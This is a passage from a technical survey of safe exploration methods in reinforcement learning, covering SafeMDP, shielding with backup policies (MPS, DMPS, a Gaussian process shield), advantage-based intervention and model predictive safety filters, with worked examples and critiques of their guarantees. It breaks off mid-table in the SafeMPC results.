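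- The *safe* states are those close enough to a state s′ in Ŝ that l_t(s′) − L × distance ≥ h.
- The *reachable* states are those in Ŝ and those that the agent can reach from Ŝ in one step.
- The *returnable* states are those from which the agent can get back to Ŝ without leaving the safe states.

For example, if L is 0.1 per metre and the lower limit at some state is 0.2 above the threshold, every state within 2 metres is safe. To find the returnable states, the algorithm starts with the set Ŝ and repeatedly adds every safe state with an action that leads into the set, until it finds no more.

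The agent may visit a new state only if it belongs to all three sets. Suppose that a rover may so far visit only its home square H, and consider five other squares on an invented map:

| Square | Safe | Reachable | Way back to H | May the rover enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Direct | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Through A | Yes |
| C | Not yet known | Yes | Direct | No |
| D | Yes | Only through C | Direct | No |
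| E | Yes | Yes | Only through C | No |

If a later measurement shows that C is safe, the rover can immediately enter both C and E. It must wait another round to enter D, because D is two steps from the squares it could visit before.

SafeMDP enlarges the set by measuring at *expanders*, which are permitted states where a measurement as high as u_t(s) would prove at least one more state safe. It chooses the expander with the widest gap between its two limits, sends the agent there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement. It stops when no expanders are left or when every remaining gap is at most a chosen accuracy ε. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that choosing states this way can make the agent travel a long way between measurements.

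### What SafeMDP guarantees

SafeMDP's guarantee has two parts, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a failure probability. The first is that the agent never enters an unsafe state during the entire exploration, so the guarantee doesn't weaken with each new plan. The second is that exploration is complete, meaning that after finitely many measurements the agent is allowed to visit every state that any algorithm could have proved safe and reachable with measurements of accuracy ε.

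If N is the number of states it could reach safely with exact measurements, the agent needs at most the first number of measurements t for which

t / (β_t γ_t) ≥ C N / ε²

Here γ_t is the maximum information gain, β_t sets the width of the confidence intervals and C depends only on the measurement noise. Halving ε makes this limit at least four times as large. A kernel that allows g to change quickly also increases the limit, because the agent has more to learn.

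Even complete exploration can miss safe ground. The agent can't reach a safe plateau surrounded by unsafe slopes, and if L is set too high, it may also miss ground that it could have crossed. With squares 1 metre apart and L = 0.1 per metre, the agent can extend its safe set only from squares at least 0.1 above the threshold, and doubling L doubles this margin.

### The rover experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP at the same coordinates on Mars, but on an area of only 120 by 70 metres, divided into squares 1 metre wide. They assumed that the rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees and set the safety threshold at 25 degrees, which allowed a climb of at most 47 centimetres from one square to the next. Driving downhill always counted as safe. Because safety depended on the direction of travel, they gave each move its own safety value. In their model of the dynamics, every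 move succeeded, as if the ground were flat, and steepness affected only safety.

The rover started on fairly flat ground with a hill on one side and, on the other, a crater that it could enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 measurements or until its first unsafe action:

- SafeMDP stayed out of the crater and explored over 80 per cent of the area that it could safely reach.
- Without the search for expanders, the rover was safe but explored only a small part of this area.
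- Without the returnable set, it soon arrived in a place with no safe path to its next target.
- Without the safety threshold, it drove across the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
- With random actions, it attempted an unsafe move after some exploration.

The guarantee doesn't cover this experiment. The theory requires limits √β_t standard deviations from the mean, with β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ), where B bounds the squared norm of g. For t = 525 and δ = 0.02, that is more than 560 standard deviations, even with γ_t = 1. Turchetta and colleagues used β_t = 2, which gives 1.4 standard deviations. They explain that this aims at safety for each measurement, not for the whole run, and that Moldovan and Abbeel do the same. They also used the Gaussian process's limits directly to decide which moves were safe, and used L only to find expanders. The experiment therefore shows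 that much narrower limits were enough on this terrain, with a kernel they had tuned for it.

NIPS accepted the paper in 2016 and published its reviews. One reviewer objected that designers rarely know L, and that no finite L exists when safety changes abruptly, as it does when a robot arm hits an obstacle. Another worried about how much a badly chosen kernel would affect the method's safety. Two reviewers wanted an experimental comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which the paper describes as computationally demanding even for small problems. The Mars results can't replace that comparison, because the two rovers had different climbing limits and the maps had different resolutions.

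### What each method must know in advance

The same crater wall is a different kind of unknown in the two methods. For Moldovan and Abbeel, it is a move that may not work, and for SafeMDP, it is a move that may cause damage. The designers therefore have to supply different knowledge:

| | Moldovan and Abbeel | SafeMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A prior belief; moves may be random | Known exactly; no randomness |
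| Danger | Losing the way home | A safety value below a known threshold |
| Starting point | Any state | Connected states known to be safe |
| Similarity between places | Contained in the prior belief | A kernel, a norm bound and a Lipschitz constant |
| Safety guarantee | For each plan, on average over the belief | For the whole run, if the assumptions hold |
| Guarantee of complete exploration | None | Up to accuracy ε |

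SafeMDP's stronger guarantees depend on knowing the dynamics. Because a safe path works every time, the agent can check each path once and then rely on it. If the rover could slip sideways into an unsafe square, a path through safe squares would no longer guarantee safety. Moldovan and Abbeel allow for slipping, but their guarantee depends on the accuracy of the prior belief. If a designer is too confident that slopes are open, the bound is too high for the real terrain, even though the calculation is correct.

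SafeMDP is also slow to add states that existing data can already prove safe. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause describe a chain of m states in which each state's lower limit is high enough to prove the next one safe. SafeMDP needs m − 1 rounds to admit the whole chain, because it extends the safe set by only one step per round. Repeating the three tests until the set stops changing would admit all of it in a single round. They also point out that SafeMDP tries to map the boundary of the entire safe region, even when the agent's task needs only a small part of it.

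*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues) considers dynamics that are unknown but not random. It assumes a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change from place to place, and its guarantee then holds with certainty instead of high probability. However, the agent must observe the results of its actions without noise.

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) also relies on similarities between states and actions to learn about safety. SafeMDP and Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm each plan their own way back, so neither needs a ready-made controller that can rescue the agent. A mistake in the assumed similarities can therefore make a trip look safe and also spoil the plan for returning.

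## Backup policies prepared in advance

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover needs several seconds to plan each move, which is too slow for a robot that has to act many times a second. If the designers already have a backup policy that can bring the robot to safety, for example by braking, the robot can check that this policy would still work instead of planning a new way back. When the learned policy proposes an action, the robot predicts whether the backup policy could still bring it to safety afterwards. If so, the robot takes the action, and otherwise it follows the backup policy. Researchers call this arrangement a *shield*.

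Hans and colleagues proposed a backup policy for their gas turbine in 2008. They test each proposed action with a *safety function*, which estimates the lowest reward the turbine would receive if the backup policy took over after that action. The lowest reward is a better sign of damage than the total, because a few high rewards can outweigh a disastrous one. For example, the turbine can receive a high reward even when damage is already unavoidable.

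Suppose the humming level must stay below 10, a limit invented for this example. The backup policy cuts the fuel setting by 0.05 per step until the setting reaches 0.50, where the humming stops growing. The setting is now 0.70 and the humming level is 3.

| Proposed fuel setting | Humming after one step | Peak if the backup then takes over | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 10.8 | Backup policy |
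| 0.70 | 4.2 | 7.2 | Learned policy |
| 0.65 | 3.9 | 5.1 | Learned policy |

A fuel setting of 0.75 looks harmless after one step, but the humming would keep growing while the backup policy reduced the fuel. If the learned policy proposes 0.75, the backup policy sets the fuel to 0.65 instead.

### Why testing one step ahead is enough

Suppose the agent knows the dynamics and they are not random, so action a in state s always leads to the state f(s, a). The designers supply a backup policy π_b and an *invariant set*, a set of safe states that the backup policy never leaves once inside. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy reaches the invariant set from there within N steps without entering an unsafe state on the way. If R is the set of recoverable states and π is the learned policy, the switching rule is

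action in state s = π(s) if f(s, π(s)) ∈ R, and π_b(s) otherwise

An agent that starts in the invariant set and follows this rule never enters an unsafe state. The proof is by induction. The first state is recoverable because it is in the invariant set. Now suppose the state at step t is recoverable. There are two cases:

- If the learned policy acts, the next state is recoverable because the test has just confirmed it.
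- If the backup policy acts, the agent takes the next step of a run that leads safely to the invariant set. The rest of that run still leads there, so the next state is also recoverable. If the agent was already in the invariant set, it stays there.

Every state is therefore recoverable, and every recoverable state is safe.

The test covers only one step of the learned policy, but up to N steps of the backup. The agent doesn't need to predict what the learned policy will propose later, because it will test those proposals too. The proof therefore holds even if the learned policy is an untrained neural network.

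### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proves this result and calls the method *model predictive shielding* (MPS). Earlier shields relied on a proof, completed in advance, that covered every state the robot might encounter, and the computation this requires can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. MPS checks only the state the robot is about to enter, by simulating the backup policy from there. If the check takes too long, the robot can treat that state as unrecoverable and take the backup's action instead, which is still safe.

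Bastani divides the backup into two parts. A *recovery policy* brings the robot to a resting position, and an *equilibrium policy* keeps it there. A running robot, for example, slows down and then stands upright. The learned policy takes over again as soon as one of its proposed actions passes the test, so the robot need not stop completely.

The designers can train the recovery policy by reinforcement learning without proving anything about it. If it works badly from some state, the simulation shows this and the test fails, so a poor recovery policy makes the shield more restrictive but not less safe. The equilibrium policy is different, because it must keep the robot safe for ever and no finite simulation can confirm that. Bastani looks for a function V and a level c such that

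V( f(s, π_b(s)) ) ≤ V(s) whenever V(s) ≤ c

V can then never rise above c, so the states with V(s) ≤ c form an invariant set. They must also all be safe.

Bastani tested MPS on a cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. The search for V requires polynomial dynamics, so Bastani approximated the cart's equations, and the proof therefore doesn't strictly cover the simulated cart. Bastani trained the policies on runs of 200 steps. In runs of that length, the learned policy was always safe without a shield, and the shield only reduced its reward. But in runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded policy visited were safe, while the shielded cart stayed safe throughout. A version with no recovery policy was also safe, but it hardly moved because it could never leave the invariant set.

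*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the method to random dynamics. Goodall and Belardinelli object that this version relies on heuristics that break the safety guarantee.

### Steering round an obstacle instead of stopping

A backup policy that always brakes will stop a robot in front of an obstacle even when it could safely drive round. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss by the *recovery regret*:

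E[ I(s) × ( V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π_b(s)) ) ]

I(s) is 1 if the backup acts in state s and 0 otherwise. V\*(s) is the highest value achievable from s, and Q\*(s, π_b(s)) is the value of taking the backup's action once and acting optimally afterwards. The average is over the states the agent visits.

Their method, DMPS, uses the same test as MPS. When a proposal fails, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that maximises

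r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where Q is the learner's own estimate of the value beyond the planning horizon n. Every state in the plan must be recoverable by the original backup policy. The agent takes the first action and repeats the procedure, or uses the backup's action if the planner finds nothing. The induction proof still works, because the planned action also leads to a recoverable state.

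Banerjee and colleagues prove that the recovery regret is at most of order γⁿ, where n is the planning horizon, if the planner can search without limit. This bound is weak for short horizons. With γ = 0.99, for example, γⁿ is still about 0.95 at 5 steps and takes 69 steps to fall to one half.

Even so, a horizon of 5 worked well in the experiments. On eight tasks with moving obstacles, DMPS needed an average of 21 interventions per episode, compared with 90 for MPS. It earned more reward on seven of the tasks and the same on the eighth. One of the largest differences in reward was in a task where the agent had to pass through gaps in two thick rotating walls. DMPS earned 13.0 there and MPS earned −0.9. With unoptimised code, planning took 0.4 seconds for each step on which the shield intervened. Both methods had an exact model of the dynamics, including the movement of the walls.

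### A shield that learns the dynamics

Goodall and Belardinelli apply the switching rule when the agent doesn't know the dynamics. They still assume that the designers can supply a backup policy and an invariant set. The backup is a linear controller, which corrects each deviation from a resting position in proportion to its size. A Gaussian process learns how the state changes, and the shield uses it to test each proposal:

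1. Start with a normal distribution around the observed state, as wide as the sensor noise.
2. Predict the distribution of the state after the proposed action, and then after each of the backup's actions, up to N steps ahead.
3. Around each predicted mean, draw an ellipsoid that extends z standard deviations in every direction.
4. Let the learned policy act only if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set, clear of all obstacles, and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

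The second step is difficult because a normal distribution doesn't stay normal when it passes through a nonlinear function. Goodall and Belardinelli use *moment matching*, which replaces the true distribution at each step with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. A linear backup policy makes it possible to calculate both exactly. If Δ is the predicted change in a single coordinate x, the new variance is

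Var(x + Δ) = Var(x) + Var(Δ) + 2 Cov(x, Δ)

The last term, the covariance term, represents the effect of the backup's corrections. Suppose the backup halves the deviation at every step, so Δ = −0.5x plus a model error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If x has a standard deviation of 0.2, the new variance is 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.02, and the standard deviation falls to 0.14. Without the covariance term, it would rise to 0.24, and the shield would reject too many proposals.

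The alternative is to simulate many random runs and check them all. With a tolerance of 0.00001 and 99 per cent confidence, this takes about 460,000 runs per test. (The paper gives 46,000, which is the number for a tolerance of 0.0001.) In a timing test on the cart-pole with a horizon of 100 steps, moment matching took 6.5 seconds, while even 5,000 sampled runs took 116 seconds.

The induction proof also needs a change, because a prediction can now be wrong. After the shield approves a learned action, the agent behaves as the test assumed until the next approval, taking that action and then following the backup. Any failure therefore means that the most recent approval was wrong. If each approval is wrong with probability at most ε, the union bound limits the failure probability over T steps to Tε.

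### How much risk the ellipsoids leave out

Goodall and Belardinelli choose z so that a normally distributed number exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations with probability ε. For ε = 0.00001, z is about 4.26. They then claim that each ellipsoid contains the state with probability at least 1 − ε, but this z is correct only for crossing a single flat boundary. In two dimensions, the probability of being outside the ellipsoid is

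e^(−z²/2) ≈ 0.00011

which is eleven times the tolerance. The difference grows with the number of coordinates:

| | ε = 0.00001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond one flat boundary | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Outside the ellipsoid, 2 coordinates | 0.00011 | 0.0010 |
| Outside the ellipsoid, 4 coordinates | 0.0011 | 0.0079 |
| Outside the ellipsoid, 11 coordinates | 0.077 | 0.24 |

The cart-pole has 4 coordinates and the hopping robot has 11. Goodall and Belardinelli give the tolerance in their main experiments as 0.00001, but most of the safety levels they state, such as 0.98 over 200 steps, fit 0.0001.

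A state outside the ellipsoid can still be safe, so these numbers are higher than the actual risk. If the ellipsoid lies on the safe side of a flat boundary, the probability of crossing that boundary is at most ε, however many coordinates there are. The same limit applies to a convex obstacle that doesn't touch the ellipsoid, because a flat boundary can be drawn between them. The cart-pole's safe set has four boundaries, two for the cart's position and two for the pole's angle, so the probability of being unsafe at any one step is at most 4ε.

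A more serious problem is that an approval covers many steps. With four boundaries and the default horizon of 20 steps, the union bound gives 80ε, or 0.008 at a tolerance of 0.0001. Over 200 approvals the bound adds up to 1.6, which is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. The real risk is probably much lower, because a run that comes close to a boundary at one step is likely to be close at the next, and the bound counts both. Dividing the tolerance ε by 80 would also fix the problem and would raise z only from 3.72 to 4.71, although the sides of the invariant set would require a little more.

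The calculation also depends on the predictions being close to normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli checked this with 5,000 samples at each step and concluded that it was broadly true, but in the basic obstacle task, 13 of the 21 steps failed at least one of their two tests. With so many samples, the tests can detect deviations too small to matter. But 5,000 samples reveal very little about events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which are the ones the shield has to exclude.

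### Results on ten tasks

The table gives the average reward at the end of training, with the probability of staying safe in brackets. The Gaussian process shield, MPS and DMPS all stayed safe with probability 1.00 on every task. PPO-Lagrangian is the penalised version of PPO.

| Task | Gaussian process shield | MPS | DMPS | Constrained Policy Optimization | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
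| Cart-pole, balancing | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 (1.00) | 188.0 (0.91) |
| Cart-pole, moving | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (0.98) | 171.0 (0.81) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.88) |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 32.5 (1.00) | 32.9 (1.00) |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.94) | 34.2 (0.00) |
| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (0.90) | 33.4 (0.15) |
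| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (0.92) | 33.4 (0.00) |
| Road | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.97) | 22.9 (0.00) |
| Road in two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 (0.97) | 24.1 (0.07) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (0.98) | 624 (0.00) |

The Gaussian process shield had the highest reward, or tied for it, on seven of the ten tasks, counting only the methods that were always safe on each task. Its lead over DMPS on the last three obstacle tasks is smaller than the standard errors. Matching MPS and DMPS is still a good result, because they knew the exact dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances.

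The shield reduced reward on the moving cart-pole. Constrained Policy Optimization obtained five times as much reward there and was safe with probability 0.98, the same level that Goodall and Belardinelli's theory guarantees for their shield. PPO-Lagrangian failed because it didn't enforce its cost budget, which was already strict at 0.01.

All these numbers are from the end of training. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge temporary safety violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated. Their algorithm also starts with a store of random experience. The shield therefore doesn't ensure safety from the first step, even with a reliable backup policy.

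On Hopper, the simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step. The score of 1,000 consists of one point per step for staying upright and none for moving forward. The learned policy never acted, so the result is evidence about the backup controller, and the Gaussian process made no difference to safety. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that the invariant set was tiny compared with the robot's normal range of movement, so the shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable.

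They estimated this set by running 256 simulations for each candidate. Even if the robot stayed in the set in every simulation, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of leaving is below 1.2 per cent.

### Where backup policies come from

Engineers can often design a backup by hand, such as braking for a car or hovering for a drone. Standard control theory also provides linear controllers for balancing near a resting position. Designing a backup this way usually requires a model of the dynamics. Goodall and Belardinelli calculated their backups from each task's equations or simulator, so they treated the dynamics as unknown only in the shield's predictions.

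The simplest backup is an emergency stop. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) use one in the MASE algorithm, presented in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. When the agent can't find any action that is safe with high probability, it stops the episode and receives a penalty, so it can learn to avoid such situations before any harm occurs. Goodall and Belardinelli consider access to an emergency reset an unrealistic assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a robot arm that can freeze in place, but not for an aeroplane in flight.

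An agent can also learn its backup policy from past failures. In *Recovery RL* (2021), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues collect examples of constraint violations. The agent learns from these to estimate the risk of a future violation, and a separate recovery policy learns to reduce that risk. The recovery policy takes over whenever a proposed action's estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold. This method requires no model or invariant set, but it needs examples of failure and doesn't guarantee that the recovery policy will work. Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER algorithm instead uses a cautious backup policy, obtained from earlier data or simulation, to stay within a cost budget.

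Curi, Lederer and colleagues train a backup against the worst plausible dynamics in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*. Searching through every function in a plausible set is impossible, so they describe each one by a *hallucinated input* η:

f(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η(s, a), where −1 ≤ η ≤ 1

Suppose a model predicts that a rover will stop 2 metres from an edge, with an error of at most 0.5 metres. An η of −1 means it stops 1.5 metres away, and an η of 1 means 2.5 metres. In simulation, an adversary learns to choose η at every step to maximise the cost, while the backup policy learns to keep the cost low. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train both without any risk to the real system.

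The result also gives an estimate of the worst-case future cost from each state, which replaces the simulation of N backup steps. When the learned policy proposes an action, the filter looks for the closest action whose expected worst-case cost stays below a threshold. In the turbine example, the shield replaced a proposed fuel setting of 0.75 with the backup's 0.65, but the filter would choose 0.74, the closest setting that passes the test. The backup policy takes over only if the current state's estimated cost is already above the threshold.

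Curi and colleagues compared the filter with three other algorithms on two simulated tasks. In one, an aeroplane had to raise its nose without letting the pitch angle exceed zero, and only the filter avoided all violations. In the other, a running robot had to keep its average speed below a limit. The filter and one other algorithm avoided violations there, and the filter earned more reward. Doing nothing was enough to stop the running robot, so only the pitch task really tested the learned backup. In both tasks, the agent acted randomly for its first ten episodes, which happened to be harmless from those starting positions.

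Their guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, because Gaussian noise will eventually push the system out of any bounded safe set. An invariant set in the strict sense requires bounded disturbances. Goodall and Belardinelli assume bounded disturbances in the dynamics, but their backup acts on sensor readings with Gaussian noise.

### Intervening when an action adds risk

Suppose a shield has a fixed risk threshold of 2 per cent and the agent is in a state where even the backup has a 5 per cent chance of failing. The shield will then reject every proposal that carries the same 5 per cent risk, including the backup's own action. The SAILR algorithm, introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), instead measures how much risk a proposal adds.

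Let Q(s, a) be the probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the backup policy. Let V(s) be the probability if the backup acts from the start. SAILR intervenes when the difference, which they call the *advantage*, exceeds a limit η (no relation to the hallucinated input):

Q(s, a) − V(s) > η

If V(s) is 0.05 and η is 0.005, the agent may take an action with a risk of 0.054 but not one with a risk of 0.06.

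The rule also limits the risk of a whole run. Each permitted action raises the backup's expected probability of failure by at most η, and the backup's own actions don't raise it at all. If the estimates are exact, the probability of failure over T steps is therefore at most

V(s₀) + Tη

With η = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, the learned policy adds at most 1 percentage point to the backup's risk. With η = 0.005, the bound reaches 100 percentage points after 200 steps, which makes it useless. The sum has the same form as the one for Goodall and Belardinelli's shield. But SAILR doesn't need an invariant set, because it compares the learned policy with a backup that may be imperfect.

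### How overriding the learner affects its training

When a shield overrides a proposed action, the agent has to decide what to record. If the learned policy proposes a fuel setting of 0.75 and the backup sets 0.65, the obvious entry, that 0.65 led to the observed result, is accurate but gives the learner no evidence about 0.75. The learner may then continue to overestimate 0.75 and propose it every time, so the backup has to keep overriding it.

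Recovery RL records the result under the proposed action instead. The learner then treats the turbine and the shield as a single system, in which proposing 0.75 produces whatever the backup does. The learner can find out that a proposal brings little reward, but it has no reason to stop making that proposal where the backup does well. SAILR penalises an intervention and treats it as the end of the episode, so the learner is better off avoiding interventions. The aim is a policy that designers can eventually run without the shield.

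When DMPS rejects a proposed action, it records two entries for the learner. One contains the action the planner took instead and its result, and the other gives the rejected proposal a large negative reward. A learner that receives only penalties can become too cautious. In Banerjee and colleagues' tasks with moving obstacles, three algorithms that trained with safety penalties or constraints but no shield learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

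A shield can also prevent the learner from discovering anything new. In the task with two rotating walls, the MPS backup pushed the agent back whenever it tried to go through the first gap. As the learned policy became less random and headed more directly for the goal, the backup in many cases intervened more often. By the end of training, the agent still couldn't get past the first wall in most runs. DMPS let the agent through, although early in training it sometimes got stuck between the walls because its value estimates were still poor. Those estimates improved with more experience, which also improved the plans.

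Goodall and Belardinelli avoid the conflict by training the policy inside the Gaussian process model, without a shield. The policy can try dangerous actions there without causing damage. Each simulated run starts from a state the real agent has visited and lasts up to 16 steps. If the policy enters an unsafe state, the run ends with no further reward. At the end of training, however, the policies were still unsafe without the shield, so a robot trained this way would need its shield for as long as it operated.

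## Backup plans recomputed at every step

A fixed backup policy can be more cautious than necessary, for example by braking where the agent could safely steer round an obstacle. *Model predictive control* (MPC) replaces the fixed policy with a search. At every step, the agent looks for a sequence of N actions whose predicted states satisfy the constraints and end in a *terminal safe set*, where a known simple controller can keep the agent safe for ever. The agent takes the first action, observes the result and searches again. If the new search fails, it follows the rest of its previous plan.

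### Why the agent never runs out of plans

Suppose the agent knows the dynamics and they are not random. It has found actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that lead through safe states x₁, x₂, … to a state x_N in the terminal safe set S. Taking u₀ brings it to exactly x₁. From there:

- The remaining actions u₁, …, u_{N−1} still lead safely to x_N.
- The terminal controller can then take one more safe step that ends in S, because S is an invariant set.

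Together these actions form a new plan of length N. By induction, an agent that starts with a valid plan has one at every later step. Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*. It depends on the terminal safe set, because a plan that was safe for only N steps could end just before a crash.

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) uses the old plan in this way to check the actions a learned controller proposes. When the dynamics are uncertain, the agent predicts a set of possible states for each step instead of a single state. Every predicted set must satisfy the constraints, and the last one must lie inside S.

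### A car with uncertain brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 75 metres from an obstacle. Full braking slows it by 4 to 8 metres per second each second, depending on the road's friction. The terminal safe set contains the states in which the car is standing still in front of the obstacle. In the worst case, the car needs v²/8 metres to stop from speed v, or 50 metres at its present speed.

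The learned policy would keep the car at its current speed. Once a second, the car checks whether it could hold that speed for one more second and still stop in time. In this simplified example, its only other option is full braking.

| Time | Speed | Distance to obstacle | Distance after one more second at this speed | Worst-case stopping distance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 75 m | 55 m | 50 m | Maintain speed |
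| 1 s | 20 m/s | 55 m | 35 m | 50 m | Brake, as in the old plan |
| 2 s | 14 m/s | 38 m | 24 m | 24.5 m | Brake |

Between seconds 1 and 2, the car decelerated at 6 metres per second squared. Suppose it uses this experience to narrow its range of possible decelerations from 4–8 to 5.5–6.5. Its worst-case stopping distance at 14 metres per second is now 17.8 metres, so it can maintain speed for another second instead of braking.

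The planning horizon also limits the speed the car can maintain. Maintaining 20 metres per second for one second and then braking to a stop can take six seconds. If the car could plan only four seconds ahead, it could maintain at most 12 metres per second, because it would have three seconds left to stop after the first second.

If the road is icy and the real deceleration is only 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop and the old plan is no longer safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the model's assumptions can make this kind of planning fail. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original planner works. This gives the agent a way to recover, but the car still can't stop in time if less than 100 metres of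 road remains.

### Changing a learned action as little as possible

A *predictive safety filter* combines such a plan with any learned policy. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, search for the valid plan whose first action is closest to the one the learner proposes. If a valid plan can start with the proposed action, the filter applies that action unchanged.

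To allow for errors in the model, they plan with constraints that get tighter at every step. If each constraint is scaled so that its limit is 1, the plan's limit after i steps is 1 − ε_i, where

ε_i = ε (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − √ρ)

Here ε sets the size of the margin, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how fast a feedback controller could cancel a deviation. The plan must also avoid states and actions for which the model is too uncertain. For any ε, a small enough model error guarantees the required safety level over the whole run if the agent has a valid plan at the start.

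Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging at 0 degrees to upright at 180 without passing 185. They used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and a horizon of 20 steps. The formula lowers the 185-degree limit to 181 after one step and 114 after 20. At 58 steps, no permitted range would be left, so a longer horizon is not always better.

The learner succeeded after eight episodes without breaking a constraint, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the learning policy broke the constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the margin by simulation, so the test doesn't show that the theorem's conditions held.

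A filter that ignores the task can also trap the agent. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) gives an example on a number line where negative positions are forbidden. The agent is at 0 and can stay or move by 1 in either direction. Position −1 has a reward of 2, position 1 has a reward of 1, and all others have none. The learner proposes moving to −1, and the filter substitutes the closest safe action, which is to stay at 0. The agent stays there forever, although it could safely earn a reward at 1.

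Their algorithm, SafeMPC, therefore searches for two plans that share the same first action. The *safety plan* leads back to the terminal safe set, and the *performance plan* estimates the long-term reward. The performance plan can extend much further into the future than the safety plan. A racing driver, for example, may have to consider the whole next corner to choose a speed, but an emergency stop takes less time.

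### Why the predicted sets grow

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method SafeMPC uses to predict a set of states. The method starts with an approximate model from physics and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's error. At each step, it encloses all plausible next states in an ellipsoid, which becomes the starting set for the next prediction.

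For a state with only one coordinate, let r_t be the largest possible deviation from the centre of the set. If we ignore the curvature of the physical model, the next deviation is at most

r_{t+1} = |a| r_t + βσ + L r_t

where a is the factor by which the physical model multiplies a deviation, βσ is the bound on the learned model's error at the centre, and L limits how quickly the unknown part of the dynamics can change with distance. Every step therefore adds a new error and also enlarges the old ones.

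For example, let a = 1.1, βσ = 0.1 and L = 0.2. The middle column below is for a plan that fixes its actions in advance, and the last column is for one that corrects each action by −0.6 times the deviation. The correction reduces a to 0.5 but makes the actions less predictable, which raises the last term from 0.20r_t to about 0.23r_t.

| Steps ahead | Largest deviation with fixed actions | Largest deviation with feedback |
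|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

With feedback, the deviation never exceeds 0.375, however long the plan is. In a real system, σ also tends to grow as the plan moves away from the data. With several coordinates, the ellipsoids add some empty space; in two dimensions, for example, the smallest ellipse around a rectangular error region has 57 per cent more area than the rectangle.

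Making the sets too large ensures that they contain the true states whenever the model is calibrated. SafeMPC's error bounds hold for all plans at once, so its guarantee doesn't weaken with time. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield instead approximates the distribution and has to add up the failure probabilities of its approvals.

In the 2019 version, the backup controller may let the system leave the terminal safe region as long as the system never breaks a constraint. Koller and colleagues therefore can't prove that the search will find a new plan at every step, so they don't claim strict recursive feasibility. But if the search fails, the old plan is still safe, and the backup controller can take over when that plan ends.

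### How far ahead to plan

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum, which it had to keep from falling over while exploring. SafeMPC began with 25 measurements from inside the safe region. In the first experiment, they could reset the pendulum to any state from which SafeMPC had a safe plan, and they compared horizons of one to five steps.

With a one-step horizon, the pendulum could go only one step outside the safe region, and the agent soon had little left to learn. A four-step horizon gave the best result. With five steps, the predicted sets were at first too large for the agent to explore effectively, but this improved as it collected data. Four steps was also the best horizon in a second experiment, which ran for 200 steps without resets. Adding a performance plan increased the information gained at every horizon except one step.

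The next experiment tested learning on a cart that had to travel 4.6 metres while balancing a pole, then stop before the end of the rail, 0.4 metres past the goal. SafeMPC used a two-step safety plan. The comparison method had no safety plan and enforced the constraints only approximately. Each setting had eight episodes, repeated six times, for a total of 48 runs per setting.

| Length of performance plan | Failed runs without safety plan | Failed runs with SafeMPC | Final cost without safety plan | Final cost with SafeMPC |
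|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | Over 1,000 |
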